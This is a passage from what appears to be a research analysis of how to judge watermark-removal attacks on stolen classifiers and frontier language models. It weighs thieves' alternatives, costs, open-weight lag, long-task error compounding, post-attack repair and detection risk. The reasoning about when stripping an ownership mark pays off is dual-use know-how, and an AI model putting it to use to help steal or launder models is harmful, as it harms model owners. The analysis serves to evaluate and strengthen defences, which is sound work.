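| The thief's situation | Best alternative | Largest tolerable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Has enough data to match the source model | Train an equal model for $43 | 0.033 points |
| Has too little data | Train a model nine points worse for $43 | 9.03 points |
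| Can buy a licence | Use the source model legally for $5,000 | 4.99 points |

For the thief with enough data, theft saves $33, which is worth 0.033 points of accuracy. Lukas and colleagues' best attacks on ImageNet lost three points for the Jia scheme and up to two for the others, so this thief would reject nearly all of them. The thief with too little data would accept them all, but a five-point limit treats the two thieves the same.

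If a thief with enough data would accept a loss of five points, each point of accuracy is worth only $6.60 to them. At that rate the whole network, which is about 75% accurate, would be worth around $500. The five-point limit therefore makes little sense for a valuable classifier unless the thief is short of data or faces a high licence fee.

A thief with little data can have reason to accept a very large loss of accuracy. In *Neural Dehydration*, new networks that thieves trained with 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures were about 45 points less accurate than the source models. If such a network were their best alternative, the thieves could accept a loss well above ten points from removing the watermark.

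But it probably isn't their best alternative, because those networks were trained from scratch, and a thief can download one that has already learned from other pictures. Lukas and colleagues cite work in which a network already trained on 300 million images learned ImageNet from as few as ten examples per class. That is 10,000 labelled pictures, compared with 1.28 million in the full training set. A successful transfer-learning attack on ImageNet would require at least 500,000 unlabelled pictures. A thief who has collected that many could probably label 10,000 of them, and might then not need the stolen model.

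A study that justifies a lenient limit on accuracy loss on the grounds that the thief has little data should report the accuracy of the best model it can train with that data and public networks. This takes much less work than most of the attacks.

### When stealing costs more than training

Removal can also take so long that a thief would accept it only if it made the model more accurate. Li and colleagues tested model extraction on a traffic-sign classifier with 96.1% accuracy. Starting from 5,000 training pictures, the thief generated more pictures, had the source model label them, and trained a copy on them. Reaching about 95% accuracy took roughly 9.5 times as long as training from scratch on the full labelled set. Nearly all of that time went on generating the pictures.

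If extraction in the ImageNet example were as expensive relative to training, it would cost $409 instead of $10. For a thief who could train an equal model for $43, the tolerable loss would then be −0.37 points, which means the derived model would have to be at least 0.37 points better than the source model to be worth extracting.

Extraction doesn't always take so much computation. Transfer learning, which Lukas and colleagues also class as extraction, took about 40% of the training time on CIFAR-10 and about a quarter on ImageNet. The main difference is that Lukas and colleagues gave the thief all the training pictures, while Li and colleagues' thief had to make most of them. Ratios of this kind are therefore hard to interpret without knowing who supplies the data. The ratio of 9.5 also compares the thief with someone who has the full labelled set. A thief with only 5,000 pictures can't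 train on that set, and might accept the extra computation.

Using pictures from other sources is cheaper but less reliable. Li and colleagues' copies reached 94.0% accuracy with 100,000 general photographs, 78.7% with 100,000 faces and 8.0% with random images. The copy trained on general photographs lost only 2.1 points, which is within most of the limits in the literature. The copy trained on faces lost 17.4 points, which exceeds all the numerical limits from the classifier studies. A thief with no traffic-sign pictures and no other classifier might still use it.

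Li and colleagues argue that a thief needs labels, pictures and computing power, and that extraction supplies only the labels. A licence would supply labels too, so an owner can reduce the loss a thief would accept by charging less for the licence, without improving the watermark. In the ImageNet example, cutting the licence fee from $5,000 to $1,000 lowers the acceptable loss from about five points to one.

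### What a frontier thief could use instead

Nobody can train a match for a frontier model (one of the most capable available) for $43. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That figure covers the whole company, including the cost of serving customers, so the share spent on training any one model is unknown. If 1% had gone into training a single model, it would have cost about $100 million, more than two million times as much as the ResNet-50.

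A thief who can't afford to train a frontier model wouldn't necessarily accept an enormous loss, because they would download or buy a model instead. The loss they would accept therefore depends on the quality of the models available rather than the cost of training one.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, scored 337, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, scored 323. The table shows where some common limits would fall if someone stole Claude Fable 5.2.

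| Model or limit | Index score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 368 |
| Lowest score if the thief may lose 5% | 350 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (free to download) | 337 |
| Lowest score if the thief must keep 90% | 331 |
| Amazon Ergo (free to download) | 323 |
| Lowest score if the thief must keep 80% | 294 |

Ignoring costs, a thief would accept a loss of at most 31 index points, or 8.4% of the leading model's score. A removal attack that only just met the 90% requirement would leave the thief with a worse model than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the thief could have downloaded instead. The attack would still count as a success in *Neural Dehydration* or *MEraser*.

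But a percentage of an index score depends on the index's zero point, which is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every score would change nothing about the models, but the same 31 points would then be 2.3% of the leader's score. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores on Epoch AI's own index of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 162 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A 5% limit would allow GPT-6 Astra to fall by about eight points, twice its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol.

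A better measure is the share of the source model's advantage that survives:

$$\frac{q_D - q_B}{q_S - q_B}.$$

The loss can be measured by the share of the stolen model's advantage over the alternative that the derived model keeps. This share equals 1 if the attack does no damage and 0 if the derived model is no better than the alternative. Shifting or stretching the scoring scale doesn't change it. A derived model that scored 350 would have lost 5% of Claude Fable 5.2's score, but it would keep only 42% of Claude Fable 5.2's advantage over Kimi K3.1 Pro.

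The best alternative also depends on who the thief is. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A business that needed 100 million output tokens a month would pay $4,000, plus the cost of input. An ordinary customer's best alternative is therefore to buy access to the source model, and the price hardly justifies stealing it. The more plausible thief is someone who wants to sell a competing service or someone Anthropic won't serve.

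The loss a thief would accept also depends on hardware. Someone who can't run a very large model may quantize or prune a stolen one until it fits on a single graphics card. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer card trail the frontier by a year or less. The thief should compare the shrunken model with one of these open models, and removing many weights could easily set the stolen model back by more than a year of progress.

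### The gap closes with time

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Raschka finds that several major open-weight models trailed closed ones at release by between 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) and 175 days (Amazon Ergo). Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report with a similar figure for Chinese models.

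If the lag stays in that range, a stolen frontier model will lose its whole advantage over free models within about half a year of its release. The loss a thief would accept shrinks throughout that period, including while the thief is removing the mark. An attack that does no damage but takes four months could therefore be worse for the thief than one that takes a week and gives up a quarter of the advantage. None of the classifier studies had to consider this, because a CIFAR-10 network that scores 94% is about as useful a year later.

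An open model's lag behind the frontier in days is only a rough guide to its value. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was only somewhat closer in 2026, at 95 days. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue. A thief in early 2025 might have accepted a large loss in the stolen model's capability and still had something far more useful than R1. A thief who wants a model for those same tasks today has much less to gain over using Kimi K3.

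Falling prices support the same conclusion. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of running a model at a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, excluding training costs. The full analysis, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), puts the fall at about 47% a quarter. The cost of the same performance therefore roughly halves in the three months or so that an open-weight model takes to catch up.

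The thief benefits from only part of this fall in price. Roodman and Bye find that the price has fallen six times as fast as the price of computing, so most of the improvement presumably comes from more efficient models and software. A thief running last year's stolen model would gain from cheaper chips but not from newer, more efficient models. Suppose the stolen model and an equally good commercial one both cost $1 per task today. After a year, the commercial price of that performance would be about eight cents. Unless the thief's costs had fallen as far, the stolen model would cost more than the commercial one, even if removing the watermark had not damaged it.

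In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) uses the same figures to argue that open models threaten the leading companies less than people think, because closed models are getting cheaper too. If that is right, a thief would find it increasingly difficult to undercut the owner on price.

### Small losses on long tasks

So far, it seems that someone who steals a frontier model could accept a fairly large loss, around 8% of an index score. But a frontier model's advantage over its rivals may lie mostly in long tasks, where a very small loss can be decisive.

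If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, it completes an $n$-step task with probability $p^n$. The table compares a hypothetical source model with a slightly worse alternative and a damaged copy.

| Model | Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 99% | 90% | 37% | 4.9% |
| Best alternative | 98.5% | 86% | 22% | 1.1% |
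| Derived model | 98% | 82% | 13% | 0.2% |

The attack lowers success per step by one percentage point, which would satisfy almost every limit in the literature. Over 100 steps, however, the derived model completes only 13% of tasks, compared with 37% for the source model, a loss of nearly two thirds. The best alternative completes 22%, so the thief would be better off using that than the derived model.

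This is consistent with the idea that a big gap lets the thief accept a big loss, as long as we measure the gap and the loss on the same scale. If costs are equal, the thief prefers the derived model whenever it is better than the alternative, however steeply value rises with quality. In the table the gap is half a point per step, so the thief would accept a loss of up to half a point per step, whether the task has ten steps or 300. It would be a mistake to measure the gap on long tasks, where it looks large, and the loss on short questions, where it looks small.

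Real steps aren't independent. A model that works with software can notice an error message and try again, and some mistakes don't matter. If the source and derived models each caught and corrected half their errors, their success per step would be 99.5% and 99%, and they would complete 61% and 37% of the 100-step tasks. This loss is smaller but still severe, and it could be greater than the single-step error rate suggests if the attack also damages the model's ability to notice its own mistakes.

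Some evidence suggests that the best models' advantage lies mainly in demanding work. Mowshowitz judges that Claude Fable 5.2 isn't appreciably better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and recommends Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already don't justify Fable's price. On everyday questions, the gap to the best alternative is close to zero, so nobody would steal the model to answer them. Most of the benchmarks in the removal studies test similarly easy tasks, such as school mathematics and short factual questions.

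### Equal scores, unequal work

Even undamaged models with similar average scores across many benchmarks can differ greatly in usefulness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

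Suppose a removal attack lowered Claude Fable 5.2's performance on real work to GPT-6.2 Astra's level. The thief would lose about a fifth of the model's measured performance on that work, but the index might not show any loss, and the attack would count as harmless under every limit in the literature. Nobody has shown that removal attacks cause this kind of damage, but a study that reports only benchmark averages couldn't rule it out.

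The comparison is limited evidence. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that an October round of the same project used 11 tasks. If the difference between two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, an average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would then be unlikely to arise by chance, though the true gap could be anywhere from a few points to more than 30. The tasks also come from a single employer, and another company might find a different gap or none.

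Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give reasons to expect benchmark scores to differ from performance on real work. Benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically for the benchmarks. Real work also requires a model to gather context and use tools. An attack could damage these abilities without affecting the model's answers to exam questions, particularly if the thief checks for damage with familiar benchmarks.

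Breaking scores down by subject can reverse a ranking. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A thief who sells a coding service would therefore do better to steal Claude Fable 5.1, despite its lower overall score. Revisions to the index can also change a score by as much as the overall lead. Mantell and Stewart give Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 166, two points above Lee's figure, so a removal study that found a two-point loss on this index would show very little.

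### Repairing the damage

After the attack, a thief can train the model further, which may restore some of the lost quality, as in the second stage of *MEraser*. The decision rule therefore uses the loss that remains after this repair, and $C_R$ includes the cost of the repair. A study that stops before the repair will overstate the loss.

Testing a pruned model before it is retrained may overstate how much of the watermark was removed. Li and colleagues pruned between 10% and 70% of the units in one layer of their watermarked classifiers, then trained the networks for ten more passes through the data. Pruning lowered both ordinary accuracy and the match with the watermark, and the training restored both. Their scheme ties the watermark to ordinary accuracy, so other watermarks may not return this way. But the result is a good reason to run the owner's test on the retrained model, since the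 thief would use that version.

Repair is probably harder for a frontier model. The thief needs examples of good work to train on, and the most convenient source is another model. The stolen model can supply them, but its answers may carry the watermark into the derived model, as often happens in extraction. An unmarked model's answers would not, but by definition that model is no better than the best alternative to the stolen one. Training on its answers would mostly teach the derived model to perform at that level, and the thief stole the model to exceed it.

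Tasks with checkable answers offer a way around this. The derived model can attempt a programming problem many times and learn from the attempts that pass the tests, without a better teacher. Such training could restore long-task skills, or even improve on the source model, but it takes a lot of computing, which raises $C_R$. I expect a well-funded rival could manage it but a lone leaker could not, which is another reason one limit can't suit both.

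### A thief who needs one capability

The usefulness requirement applies only to the abilities the thief values. A thief who wants a model to find software vulnerabilities would not care if removing the watermark damaged its French or its knowledge of history.

The gap between closed models and the best open-weight alternative may be wider in cybersecurity than it is overall. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, performs at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That is about twice the overall lag that Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Part of the difference could be due to timing, because Barry's comparison dates from October and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November.

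The measured loss may be mostly in areas the thief doesn't care about. Suppose a thief wants a model for cybersecurity, and the model scores 80 in that and four other subjects. An attack lowers the cybersecurity score to 78 and halves the other four. The average falls to 47.6, about 60% of the original, so the attack fails every limit in the literature. But if the best alternative model scores 70 on cybersecurity, the thief has kept 80% of the stolen model's advantage in that subject and would be satisfied.

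Averaging the loss across capabilities can therefore make a watermark seem more robust than it is. It can also make one seem less robust, as with the coding service above, when removal mainly damages the one subject that the thief sells. Reporting the loss and the gap for each capability avoids both errors. For dangerous capabilities such as finding vulnerabilities, it would be prudent to count a removal as successful if the derived model beats the best alternative on that capability, even if it does worse on all the others.

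### A model that nobody tests

A thief can also keep the mark and hope that nobody notices. If the owner would catch the thief with probability $p$ and the penalty is $F$, keeping the mark is worth $V(q_S) - pF$. With a constant value per point, removing it is better only if the loss is below

$$\frac{pF - C_R}{v}.$$

This is a second upper bound, and the thief's real limit is the lower of the two. The classifier thief who has too little data, for example, would accept a loss of up to nine points rather than have no stolen model. With a 20% chance of discovery and a penalty of $20,000, the expected penalty is $4,000, so the $10 attack is worth running only if it loses less than about four points. If the loss is between four and nine points, the thief would rather use the marked model and risk discovery.

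If the thief never offers the model to the public, $p$ may be close to zero, and the thief wouldn't accept any loss because removing the watermark would gain them nothing. For example, a company that used a stolen model only to write its own software, or a government that used one to search for vulnerabilities, would never have to answer the owner's queries. The threat models in Nasery et al. and Lukas et al. don't cover this case, because their thieves offer the model to other people.

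For such a thief, the robustness of the mark is almost irrelevant. A watermark in the generated text could still help if the thief published enough of it, so marks that an owner can read from text have an advantage over those that need secret queries. Otherwise the owner depends on a leak or a seizure that exposes the weights. Nobody in the known incidents is known to have removed a mark, as we would expect if they thought discovery unlikely or didn't much fear it.

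### Matching the evaluation to the model

Accuracy is a reasonable measure of usefulness for a small classifier because the model does one job. How much accuracy a thief would give up depends on what the thief could have trained instead. Even a one-point limit on the loss may be too lenient for a thief with plenty of data, while a ten-point limit may be too strict for one with very little. A removal study should therefore give the thief a stated amount of data, train the best alternative with that data and any suitable public network, and report its accuracy and cost alongside those of the derived model. Readers can then work out which attacks would be worthwhile, given the value they place on each point of accuracy.

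For a frontier language model, researchers should test the source model, the derived model and the best alternative on the same difficult tasks, including long ones. For each capability, they should report what share of the source model's advantage over the alternative the derived model keeps. They should also date the comparison, because a new open-weight release can make a previously successful removal pointless. Average scores on short benchmarks are still a useful first filter. A derived model that clearly scores below the best alternative on them is unlikely to beat it on longer tasks, though the average can hide a single capability that the thief wanted.

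Long tasks are expensive to run and grade, but researchers need many of them to compare models reliably. In the example above, the source model completed 37% of the 100-step tasks and the best alternative completed 22%, a difference of 15 points. With 11 tasks per model, the standard error of that difference would be about 19 points. About 70 tasks would reduce it to 7.5 points, half the difference. Kan and colleagues' benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, which would give a standard error of about four points. That is small enough to distinguish the source model from the best alternative, but too large to detect the loss of a tenth of the source model's advantage.

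The loss may also become harder to measure as models improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a capability update from the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. If researchers can't measure a frontier model's advantage precisely, they can't say precisely how much of it an attack has destroyed. They can still estimate a range for the advantage that remains, but if that range includes zero, they haven't shown that the thief gained anything.
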